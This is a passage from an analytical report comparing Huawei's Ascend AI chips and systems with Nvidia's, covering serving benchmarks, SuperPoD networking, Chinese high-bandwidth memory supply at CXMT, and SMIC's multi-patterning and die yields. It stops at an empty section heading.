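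*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Huawei and the Chinese firm SiliconFlow, reports measurements for both stages on the older 910C. The researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 with 96 chips on prefill and 160 on decode. They converted the model to 8-bit integers, which the 910C can process quickly, and its scores on 16 benchmarks barely changed. Each chip handled 5,655 tokens per second in prefill and 1,943 in decode. Both rates are about 90% of what an Nvidia H100 achieved with SGLang, a popular serving program, although the 910C's peak 8-bit rate is only about three quarters of the H100's.

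They also measured utilisation on the attention step, in which the model relates each token to earlier ones:

| Utilisation in the attention step | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H800 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of peak arithmetic, when arithmetic is the limit | 65.4% | 66.7% |
| Share of peak memory bandwidth, when memory is the limit | 84.1% | 89.6% |

On this model, Huawei lost almost nothing by spreading the work across many chips. But Huawei tuned the software for that one model on its own machine and compared the results with 2022-generation Nvidia chips, and none of these tests involved training. The paper's prefill figure of 6,688 tokens per second holds only if the work is perfectly balanced between chips, so 5,655 is the better figure.

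Generating tokens faster for each user greatly reduces a chip's total output. Each chip reached the 1,943 tokens per second while handling 96 requests, with a wait of about 50 milliseconds per token. When Zuo and colleagues cut the wait to 15 milliseconds, each chip could handle only 8 requests, and its output fell to 538 tokens per second. Nvidia's chips face the same trade-off, but each has more memory bandwidth.

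### The 8,192-chip SuperPoD

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD has 21 times as many chips as CloudMatrix. In Liao and colleagues' design, a rack has eight boards with eight chips each. Every chip has a direct link to the 7 others on its board and to 7 on other boards, and reaches the remaining 49 in the rack through a neighbour. Sixteen racks, each with direct links to six others, make a pod of 1,024 chips. Large switches then join eight pods.

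CloudMatrix's chips can all send at full speed at once, but a network that allowed this for 8,192 chips would need an enormous number of switches and optical parts. Liao and colleagues estimate that it would account for 67% of the whole system's cost. Their design uses 98% fewer large switches and 93% fewer optical modules, which cuts the network's share to 20%, but distant chips have to share the links between them. Huawei advertises 2 terabytes per second for each chip, or about 1 in each direction, but that is how fast a chip can put data into the network. How much reaches a distant chip depends on what the other chips are sending. Epoch points out that Huawei hasn't published the system's bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half can send data to the other, so outsiders can't work out how bad the congestion would be.

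Huawei's simulations suggest that the slowdown would be mild. With direct links instead of switches inside the racks, training ran at 93 to 96% of its speed on a full-bandwidth network, and using direct links between racks as well slowed it by less than another 1%. These results come from the company's own simulator, which it checked against prototype hardware. The finished product may also differ from the simulated one. The design in the paper uses mostly electrical cables, whereas Xu described optical links between all the cabinets and said that Huawei had made them 100 times more reliable.

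Xu's own projections show some loss of training efficiency as systems grow. The Atlas 960 SuperPoD, which Huawei has planned for late 2027, will have 15,488 chips and 3.75 times the peak arithmetic of the Atlas 950. Xu expects it to train models 3.2 times as fast and serve them 4.1 times as fast. Utilisation would therefore fall by about 14% in training but rise slightly in serving, probably because each chip's memory bandwidth more than doubles.

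The SuperPoD best suits sparse mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many blocks of parameters ("experts") and send each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token, so each token uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. An operator can put each expert on its own die. Each die then has few parameters to read, which makes up for its low memory bandwidth, and has more memory left for users' conversations. The chips have to exchange many messages, but each message is small, so the links' low bandwidth matters less.

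Spreading the experts across more dies still slows communication. On CloudMatrix, each die could send tokens to experts at 71 gigabytes per second across 8 dies, but only 54 across 256. That was still faster than the 39 that DeepSeek's software got from 256 Nvidia H800s. Nobody has published the same measurement for thousands of chips.

Xu said the SuperPoD will have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's next system, but that figure counts Nvidia's logic dies, and each Nvidia chip contains two. Nvidia's system has 72 finished chips, so the SuperPoD has 114 times as many. Each SuperPoD chip is about 17 times weaker than an Nvidia chip, not eight times weaker, as counting dies would suggest. Seven Nvidia racks would slightly exceed the peak arithmetic performance of the SuperPoD's 160 cabinets.

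Other companies also build large systems. Google links up to 9,216 of its TPUv7 chips, and since each has more than four times the arithmetic speed of an Ascend 950, the full system has about five times the peak arithmetic of Huawei's. The distance between chips affects communication in Google's network. In China, Sugon and Lenovo showed large linked systems alongside the Atlas 950 at a conference in July, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026).

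### CANN against CUDA

Developers write programs for Nvidia chips with CUDA, a set of tools that Nvidia has improved over many years with the help of the leading AI labs. Huawei's equivalent is CANN, which dates from 2018. It turns a model written in a common framework such as PyTorch into instructions for Ascend chips. It also includes libraries of ready-made routines for tasks such as multiplying matrices or exchanging data between chips. When a lab invents a new kind of layer, the libraries may not have a fast routine for it, and someone has to write one.

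Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* puts the number of CANN developers at more than four million, still far fewer than CUDA has. Huawei has been trying to close the gap by making most of CANN open source. Earlier Ascend chips worked mainly on long, regular blocks of data, but the 950 can also run many small threads, as CUDA programs do. This should make it easier to move software over from Nvidia.

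Clever software can partly make up for weak hardware. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that many of DeepSeek's methods are ideal for chips with slow links, such as the Nvidia H800s on which DeepSeek reported training its V3 model. But DeepSeek was building on Nvidia's mature software. Users of Huawei's Ascend chips may have to deal with immature tools as well as weaker hardware.

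### What DeepSeek has done with Ascend

DeepSeek's experience, the best evidence from outside Huawei, differs sharply between training and serving. In 2025 the lab tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the two teams couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. As far as I can tell, nobody has published enough detail to separate the possible causes, such as failing chips, slow links and bugs in Huawei's CANN software. The failure shows that training on Ascend was too hard for one of China's best labs even with Huawei's help, but a single attempt doesn't show that it's impossible.

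Serving has gone much better. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 with software adapted to Ascend and CANN. It had given Huawei early access but hadn't offered it to Nvidia or AMD. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's whole range of large Ascend systems could run V4 on release day.

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, a September 2026 Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. That would be about 20 full SuperPoDs, and half of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make this year. The site would equal about 24,000 Nvidia B300s in peak 4-bit arithmetic and 80,000 in memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth is the better measure here because DeepSeek wants the chips for running its models.

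The same report found that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese labs still rely largely on Nvidia chips for training and use more domestic chips to run the finished models. If Ascend were nearly as good for training, the labs would have strong reasons to switch, since Nvidia's best chips are hard to get and Beijing wants them to buy Chinese chips.

### The two companies' roadmaps

Huawei brought the Ascend 960DT forward in September 2026, and now plans to release the 960PR in the third quarter of 2027, the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. It also plans to link up to 100,000 chips in one cluster. The table compares its main chips with Nvidia's. The memory figures for the 960 and 970 come from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, and those for Rubin Ultra are Epoch's central estimates.

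| | Huawei chip | 4-bit petaflops | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Nvidia chip | 4-bit petaflops | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 2 | 4 | Rubin | 35 | 22 |
| 2027 | Ascend 960DT | 4 | 9.6 | Rubin | 35 | 22 |
| 2028 | Ascend 970 | 8 | 14.4 | Rubin Ultra | 38 | 31 |

If both companies kept to these figures, the arithmetic gap per chip would shrink from 17.5 times to about 5 times by the end of 2028, and the bandwidth gap from 5.5 times to about 2 times. Huawei would be catching up faster than the long-lead camp usually describes, but this probably won't last. The 970 was due only in the last quarter of 2028 on Huawei's original schedule, so Rubin Ultra will compete with the 960 for most of that year. Nvidia also plans to start shipping Feynman in 2028, with stacked logic dies made on a much denser process. Huawei must get most of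 its gains by fitting more silicon into each package, because its manufacturing process will hardly improve by then.

Nvidia is also copying the part of Huawei's strategy that works, linking more chips in one fast network. Nvidia's network will grow from 72 chips to 576 with Rubin Ultra, and perhaps to 1,152 with Feynman. Huawei will still have larger systems, but each extra chip helps less once a group is big enough to hold the model and carry its heaviest traffic.

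### Which work can move to weaker chips

Many weaker chips best replace fewer strong ones when serving a large sparse model to many people at once. Requests are independent, the operator can spread the experts across hundreds of dies, and most users will accept 50 milliseconds per token. For this workload, the published results roughly support McGuire's working assumption that China can link its chips without loss. Prefill also works well, because long prompts keep even a chip with slow memory busy. So do large numbers of small experiments, if each fits on a few chips and the software already runs.

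Very fast answers are harder to produce with many weaker chips, because adding chips doesn't shorten the communication delay between them. On CloudMatrix with 256 dies, sending tokens to the experts and collecting the results took about 0.3 milliseconds per layer, and a large model has dozens of layers that have to run one after another.

A single huge training run is the hardest job for many weaker chips, because it combines heavy traffic, frequent failures and new software that nobody has tuned. Huawei's simulations imply only a small loss, while DeepSeek's failure suggests a large one, and no public data from a big SuperPoD shows which is right. Training is also becoming more like serving. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by generating many attempts at a task and learning from the good ones. Generating the attempts is the same work as serving, so a lab could do it on Ascends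 and keep its Nvidia chips for updating the parameters.

All this favours Huawei in decode, where it is closest to Nvidia chip for chip. But decode also needs the fast memory that Huawei has least of. Of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch expects in 2026, only about 320,000 are 950DTs.

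## Memory supply and how many AI chips China can make

Huawei makes so few 950DTs mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that China could fabricate enough logic dies for more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, but enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000. Beijing apparently also considers HBM scarcer, since in 2025 trade talks it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not the ones on lithography machines or on access to TSMC.

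### How memory makers build HBM

The dies in an HBM stack are DRAM, the working memory of any computer. According to the hardware news site ServeTheHome, SK Hynix etches narrow holes into a memory wafer and fills them with copper to make vertical connections called through-silicon vias. It then adds the rest of the wiring, grinds the wafer down to a few hundredths of a millimetre, cuts it into dies and tests them. It stacks eight or more good dies on a base die that exchanges data with the processor. Because the stack sits right beside the processor, there is room for far more wires between them than on a circuit board. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data lines and an HBM4 stack has 2,048, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM Options Increase As AI Demand Soars*.

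Thin dies warp and crack, and one bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer were bonded correctly 97% of the time, 78% of 8-layer stacks would work, but only 69% of 12-layer stacks and 61% of 16-layer ones. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that the yield of the vertical connections becomes a critical bottleneck at 12 or 16 layers. Even the leading makers have had trouble with cracking and heat in their 12-layer HBM4.

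AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) puts memory at about half the production cost of an AI chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron process 97% of the world's HBM wafers.

### Thirteen million foreign stacks

The December 2024 controls on HBM gave firms about a month to comply. Chinese buyers had expected them and had been stockpiling Samsung's HBM2E, an older generation, since early that year, and China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024, according to Asia Times. SemiAnalysis puts the total at 13 million stacks, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline.

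A 910C needs eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI estimates how much of this Huawei had left at the start of 2026. At 16 gigabytes per stack, the stockpile held 208 million gigabytes, and Epoch assumes that Huawei got 80% of it, or 166 million. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 (300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128) would have used about 122 million if one package in five failed. The remaining 45 million gigabytes are enough for another 280,000 910Cs. Memory smuggled in during 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for 150,000 more, so Epoch expects Huawei to make 430,000 in 2026, which would use up the stockpile.

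SemiAnalysis had expected the memory stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, and Huawei's output to fall from 805,000 AI chips that year to at most 300,000 in 2026. Epoch now expects Huawei to make 1.5 million in 2026. The forecasts differ mainly because Huawei's 950PR chip uses slower memory that China can make in quantity. SemiAnalysis had considered this option but thought such memory unsuitable for leading language models.

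### CXMT

China's best hope for its own HBM is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), in Hefei. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), another SemiAnalysis report, traces its technology to Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT licensed Qimonda's patents and hired engineers from Germany, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, while state investors funded nearly a decade of losses. It now ranks fourth in DRAM, with 9% of the world's revenue, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026).

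Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to process about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, not far behind Micron's 385,000. But at the end of 2025, only about 5,000 of the 265,000 wafers CXMT processed each month went to high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Part of the reason is that CXMT earns a much higher margin on ordinary memory at present prices. A wafer of ordinary memory also holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. In the first quarter of 2026 the company's operating margin was about 70%, almost entirely from ordinary memory. The prospectus for its July share sale didn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect the number of wafers used for HBM to increase twentyfold, to 100,000 a month, by the end of 2028, partly because they think the government will insist on it.

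The other reason is low yield. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 35% of the dies CXMT makes for 8-layer HBM3 are functional and that 70% of the stacks survive assembly, so only about a quarter of the potential output is usable.

CXMT has since moved on to HBM3E, the generation that the South Korean firms began selling in 2024. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that CXMT had begun making small quantities. Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon were testing samples, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives 2027 as the earliest date for commercial use. In October 2026, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, said that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, against about 70% at SK Hynix. One source said that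 CXMT's HBM3E performs more like SK Hynix's HBM3.

The number of AI chips China can make depends more on how many working HBM stacks its companies produce than on which generation of HBM they make. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, found that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as late as November. Estimates of the generational lag vary. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, is optimistic, describing the lag as "one cycle, not one decade" and expecting HBM4 from CXMT in 2027. People familiar with CXMT put the lag at three to five years, according to The Tribune's *Chinas CXMT starts small-scale HBM3E production to supply domestic AI chipmakers*.

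### From wafers to computing power

Epoch AI has published the most complete estimate of what Chinese HBM allows Huawei to make. For 2026, the calculation goes like this:

1. **Wafers.** Epoch takes CXMT's HBM wafers from SemiAnalysis: 5,000 a month in 2025, 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. It treats these as rates that CXMT reaches only at the end of each year, and allows five months to turn a new wafer into a finished chip. Chips finished in 2026 therefore come from wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. Multiplying 30,000 by 12 would give 360,000 wafers, but the two adjustments cut the result to a quarter, or about 90,000.
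2. **Huawei's share.** Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM, falling to 65% by 2028 as other Chinese chip designers grow. It also gets everything from XMC, a smaller maker whose output Epoch sets at a tenth of CXMT's.
3. **Chips.** Each 950DT made in 2026 has four stacks of 24 gigabytes. After losses in memory production and packaging, there is enough for about 240,000 chips.
4. **Computing power.** At about 0.5 H100e each, these chips add up to roughly 120,000 H100e.

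The 240,000 chips contain 960,000 stacks, and Huawei's supply equals 85% of CXMT's output, so each CXMT wafer provides about 12 or 13 stacks for finished chips. That is around 100 working dies from a wafer that holds several hundred, which is consistent with the yield Wang and colleagues estimate.

Epoch applies a similar method to Nvidia, assuming that it uses 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in 2027 and 2028. Huawei's 120,000 H100e would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's output in 2026. By 2028, Huawei would make just under a million H100e from Chinese HBM, about 1% of Nvidia's nearly one hundred million.

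That 1% is a different measure from the "less than 4%" that Epoch gives for Huawei's output in 2026, which includes chips with any kind of memory:

| Huawei's 2026 chips | Memory | Number | H100e | Share of Huawei's computing power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 | 43% |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 | 38% |
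| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 | 14% |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | 5% |

The 910C drops out of this table once the stockpile runs out, and chips with Chinese HBM will have to replace it. If CXMT adds capacity steadily, about four times as many of its HBM wafers will reach finished chips in 2027 as in 2026. That would be just about enough to replace the 910C's computing power, so Huawei's output of chips with HBM might hardly grow in 2027 even if everything at CXMT goes to plan.

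Other estimates of Chinese HBM production in 2026 are higher than Epoch's. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected 2 million stacks from CXMT. AI Frontiers expected about 7 million from all Chinese makers, enough for 600,000 chips with eight stacks each, but called its estimate highly uncertain. Epoch's figures imply about 1.2 million stacks in finished chips, though those stacks are larger. Much of the difference could come from timing, because Epoch's two timing adjustments change its result by a factor of four. Downing's report suggests that even Epoch's number may be too high.

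### Why more memory doesn't close the gap

The gap between the two companies is the gap in usable memory multiplied by the gap in what each gets out of a gigabyte. Epoch AI's medians, with Huawei using only Chinese HBM, are:

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total computing power | about 200× | about 100× |
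| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

In 2026, almost all of the gap in computing power comes from the amount of memory. By 2028, CXMT's expansion has closed most of the difference in memory, but the total gap only halves because Nvidia gets nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte. Memory is still the binding constraint in Epoch's model, but adding more would help Huawei much less than it would help Nvidia.

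The ninefold figure arises because Huawei's memory per H100e is rising while Nvidia's is falling. Huawei's 950DT, with 96 gigabytes, has about 190 gigabytes per H100e, and Nvidia's 2026 chips have about 70. For 2028, Epoch's figures imply roughly 280 for Huawei and 31 for Nvidia. Nvidia is cutting the memory on its next flagship while raising its speed, and Huawei is adding memory faster than arithmetic. Huawei's approach is partly a design choice, since plenty of memory helps a chip serve large models to many users. If Huawei stayed at 190 gigabytes per H100e, the 2028 gap would be closer to 70 times than 100. But Huawei would then need more logic for every gigabyte, which might make SMIC's wafers the new limit.

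For decode, memory bandwidth is a better measure than arithmetic, and it reduces the gap to 71 times in 2026 and 32 times in 2028. By this measure, Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM would still amount to only 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

### Smuggled HBM, ordinary memory and an optimistic 2030

HBM is easier to hide than a finished AI chip. After the 2024 controls, several Taiwanese firms reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors. The controls didn't cover memory already part of a chip, and buyers could remove it in China. SemiAnalysis thought this trade had stopped by September 2025, since the firms' revenues had returned to normal. But Wang and colleagues reported in June 2026 that Chinese companies were still getting HBM3 through foreign offices, partner companies and partly assembled modules.

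Nobody has a good estimate of how much memory has been smuggled. Epoch AI looked at the monthly revenues of two Samsung distributors allegedly involved in the smuggling, treated revenue above the usual level as smuggled memory, and converted it to gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte. This produced the figure of 80,000 chips in the table, which Epoch calls highly speculative.

Epoch then considered a scenario in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese makers, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100e to about 11 million. It would have about as much HBM as Nvidia, whose supply that year is 11 times Huawei's domestic supply, but would produce only 11% as much computing power.

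Huawei could also avoid HBM altogether, as it has with the 950PR, which has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Epoch expects 750,000 950PRs this year, carrying about four times as much memory in total as all the 950DTs with Chinese HBM. Epoch sees no sign in Huawei's roadmap through 2029 that the company will put slower memory in more of its chips, and leaves such memory out of its 1% estimate. That may be too cautious, because if next year's 960PR resembles the 950PR, Huawei could keep selling large numbers of chips for prefill while HBM remains scarce. The 1% is therefore better read as an estimate of what Chinese HBM can support than as a forecast of Huawei's total output.

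The last test assumes that Chinese memory production grows very quickly this decade. Epoch assumed that all Chinese makers together would have capacity for 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030, with 30% going to HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make about 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia makes in 2028. Some analysts expect a capacity of 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month instead, and by the same calculation Huawei would make 8 to 13 million H100e.

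This scenario is generous about chips as well as memory. It assumes that Huawei makes the Ascend 980 throughout 2030, with 384 gigabytes of memory and 16 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic, although Huawei hasn't published those specifications. Such a chip would need about 95 gigabytes per H100e, a third of the 2028 figure.

### The world shortage and Chinese chip prices

Memory is scarce worldwide because AI companies want so much of it. Wang and colleagues estimate that DRAM supply will fall short of demand by a high single-digit percentage in 2026 and by more than 10% in 2027, and that the shortage could last through 2028. According to Wallstreetcn's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*, Micron's chief executive also expects supply to be tight beyond 2027 because new factories take so long to build.

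High prices both hurt and help China. They give CXMT a reason to keep making ordinary memory, and they give foreign makers, which can sell everything they produce, even less reason to risk breaking the controls. But they are also paying for CXMT's expansion. The Korea Times reports that CXMT made a profit of 54.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, and its July share sale raised another 66.6 billion.

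Chinese AI chips have become much more expensive. Citing three unnamed sources, Reuters reported in September 2026 that Huawei had raised its quoted price for the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months (full report in The Standard, *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*). Reuters also reported that Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%, and that the smaller firms MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had made similar increases. Cambricon said it had announced no price rise. The sources blamed the cost of HBM, which Chinese firms increasingly buy on the grey market for several times the normal price.

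The price gap between the two versions of the Ascend 950 gives a rough idea of what fast memory is worth in China. Both have the same logic dies, but the 950PR costs a little over 80,000 yuan, about a third as much as the 950DT. Most of the difference probably reflects the memory and how badly customers want it. The 950PR's price has also risen by about a third since January, even though it uses no HBM, so the shortage of ordinary memory may be raising costs too.

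Nvidia has the largest HBM allocation in the world, but it is also economising on memory. Early reports put its Rubin Ultra chip at a terabyte, and Nvidia is now considering perhaps as little as 192 gigabytes. The cut would barely change the chip's H100e, and the saved memory could go into more chips. But each chip would hold less of a model and fewer user conversations, so the ninefold advantage per gigabyte would overstate how much more useful work Nvidia's customers get.

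### The assumptions that matter most

The amount of memory on Nvidia's Rubin Ultra may be the most important number in the 2028 comparison, and it doesn't depend on China. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, which gives a gap of roughly 100 times. If Nvidia had kept to a terabyte, the same HBM would make about a quarter as many chips, and the gap would be roughly 25 times. At 192 gigabytes, it would be about 130 times, if Nvidia could get enough logic dies and packaging for the extra chips.

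On the Chinese side, the result depends most on how many wafers CXMT uses for HBM and on its yield. The planned 100,000 HBM wafers a month are a fifth of the capacity that Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have by the end of 2028, so Beijing could order CXMT to use a much bigger share for HBM. Yields could also improve faster than Epoch assumes. If CXMT used twice as many wafers and got twice as many good stacks from each, Huawei would make about 4 million H100e in 2028, or 4% of Nvidia's output.

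HBM supply could also turn out lower. AI Frontiers cites an analysis in which CXMT has enough equipment to make HBM only through 2026 or 2027, and then struggles to expand and to move to newer generations. The US government has not put CXMT on the Entity List, which would block most American suppliers from selling to it, partly because Japan lobbied on behalf of the toolmaker Tokyo Electron. The 2028 figure depends on a large expansion after 2026, so adding CXMT to the list could affect it more than anything CXMT does to improve yield.

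Huawei's share of Chinese HBM affects comparisons between companies more than comparisons between countries. Under Epoch's assumptions, 35% of CXMT's HBM goes to other Chinese chip designers by 2028. If those designers got as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei, they would add nearly 50% to Huawei's total, bringing China to about 1.5% of Nvidia's output.

The origin of the 950DT's memory is also uncertain. Huawei calls the memory HiZQ 2.0 and describes it as its own technology, but Downing notes that the company doesn't say who makes it. Epoch estimates that three quarters of this year's 950DTs use Chinese HBM and one quarter use smuggled HBM, based mostly on what CXMT should be able to supply. If most of them use smuggled HBM instead, production of Huawei's best chip depends much more on how well the US and its allies enforce export controls.

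Epoch assumes that memory stays scarcer than logic dies and packaging through 2028. If it doesn't, Huawei will make fewer chips than estimated here. Slower memory and chips with less memory both get around the HBM shortage by using more logic dies, so they help only as long as SMIC can supply enough dies.

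## Fabrication without the best lithography machines, and the engineers it needs

SMIC makes its logic dies by lithography. A machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and the factory then etches the pattern into the layer underneath. The factory repeats these steps dozens of times to build up the transistors and the wiring above them. The best machines SMIC can buy use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and put a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer to focus the light more sharply. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light. Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that EUV machines print more difficult patterns in fewer steps, which leaves fewer chances for error. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and export controls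 have kept it from selling any to China.

### Printing lines finer than the light allows

The pitch of a pattern is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. The finest pitch a machine can print in a single exposure is roughly

pitch = 2 × k × wavelength ÷ NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in, and is 1.35 for the best DUV machines. The factor k depends on the factory's skill and can't go much below 0.28. These values give a minimum pitch of about 80 nanometres. The same calculation for a standard EUV machine, with an NA of 0.33, gives 23 nanometres, although factories stay above that in practice.

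Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, cut open the Kirin 9030 Pro, a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's most advanced process, N+3. They measured the pitch of each wiring layer, which is the distance from one wire to the next. The middle layers have pitches of 80 nanometres or more, which SMIC can print in one exposure. Two of the lower layers have pitches of 38 and 40 nanometres, which require double patterning, and the lowest has a pitch of 32.5 nanometres, which requires quadruple patterning.

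In double patterning, the machine prints lines at twice the final pitch. The factory coats them with a thin film, etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of each line, and then removes the lines. This leaves two thin walls in place of each line, at half the original pitch. Quadruple patterning repeats the process, using the walls as the lines. SMIC probably makes the fins of its transistors (the ridges of silicon that carry the current) this way, halving the pitch from 128 nanometres to 64 and then to 32. The result is a plain grid, so the wafer has to go back through the machine for exposures that cut the lines into separate wires. *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, from the German technology news site heise, reports that some layers now apparently need up to four exposures.

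If a layer needs four exposures instead of one, a lithography machine gets through only a quarter as many wafers on that layer, so the factory needs more machines for the same output. It also needs more masks and more rounds of coating and etching. Each exposure has to line up with the earlier ones, and a small error can ruin the die. According to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, ASML is not allowed to sell China machines that align exposures more accurately than 1.5 nanometres, although its newest machines are accurate to less than 1 nanometre.

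In return, SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6, which uses EUV. News reports sometimes call N+3 a 5 nm process, but *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, from the chip teardown firm TechInsights, places it in the 7 nm class, well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. Density also doesn't guarantee efficiency. Ahmad and Wagner found that Apple's low-power core is 20% faster on whole-number arithmetic than the Kirin's fastest core and uses 1 watt instead of 4.5. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's core designs, but much of it is due to the older process.

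### Why Huawei shrank its dies

The simplest model of yield assumes that defects fall at random and that a single one kills a die:

Y = exp(−D × A)

Y is the yield, D is the number of defects per unit of area, and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a 137 mm² Kirin phone die. That gives D = −ln(0.7) ÷ 1.37 cm², or 0.26 defects per square centimetre. An 800 mm² die from the same factory would then have a yield of exp(−0.26 × 8), or about 12%.

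The table below applies the same defect density to Huawei's AI chips. Its last column also accounts for the space that large dies waste at the edge of a round wafer.

| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kirin phone processor | 137 | 70% | 320 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 18% | 14 |
| Near the maximum size | 800 | 12% | 8 |

With two dies in each Ascend, a wafer makes about 25 950s but only seven 910Cs. A 950 has less computing power than a 910C (0.5 H100e against 0.77), but a wafer of 950s provides 2.3 times as much in total. McGuire suggested in a CFR paper that the weaker 2026 chip could mean SMIC was struggling to make high-performing dies at scale. The table supports this and also suggests that Huawei responded sensibly.

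TechInsights seems to have moved in the same direction. In March, it predicted in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that N+3 wouldn't be viable for data center chips because yields on large dies would be too low. By May, it was arguing in *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give Chinese firms reasonable yields and large volumes.

The formula probably underestimates the yield of big dies a little. Real defects cluster, so more dies have none than the formula predicts, and a designer can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the chip.

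Published yields for Chinese AI dies look scattered:

- An early CSIS estimate, which Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reported, was 20% for fully working 7 nm chips, with about 75% of 910Cs then surviving packaging.
- Tom's Hardware also gave about 20% for Cambricon's AI chips.
- Morgan Stanley estimated about 30% for SMIC's 7 nm process in 2025, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tăng gấp 5 lần sản lượng chip tiên tiến*.
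- Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, gives 20% to 40% for the 910C, and cites an August 2026 Goldman Sachs forecast of 50% for SMIC by 2030 and 75% by 2035.

A 26% figure attributed to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has also circulated since September 2026, but none of the Center's publications seem to contain it.

Differences in die size explain much of the apparent disagreement between yield estimates. A yield of 20% on a 665 mm² die and 70% on a phone die imply nearly the same number of defects per unit area. Hart's comparison with yields above 90% at leading foundries means little without a die size, since a process that yields 90% on a 100 mm² die would yield only 50% on one as large as the 910C's.

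Low yield limits how many chips Huawei can make more than it hurts Huawei's finances. If SMIC charged $20,000 for a wafer, each wafer would make about 19 Ascend 950s after packaging losses. The logic in each would cost about $1,100, and Huawei sells the chips for roughly $12,000 to $37,000. Better yields alone also can't close Huawei's gap with Nvidia, which is a factor of about 25. If Goldman's 50% yield figure refers to dies the size of the 910C's, the 950's dies would yield about 66%, which would nearly double output from the same wafers. Even perfect yield would less than triple it.

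### How many advanced wafers China makes

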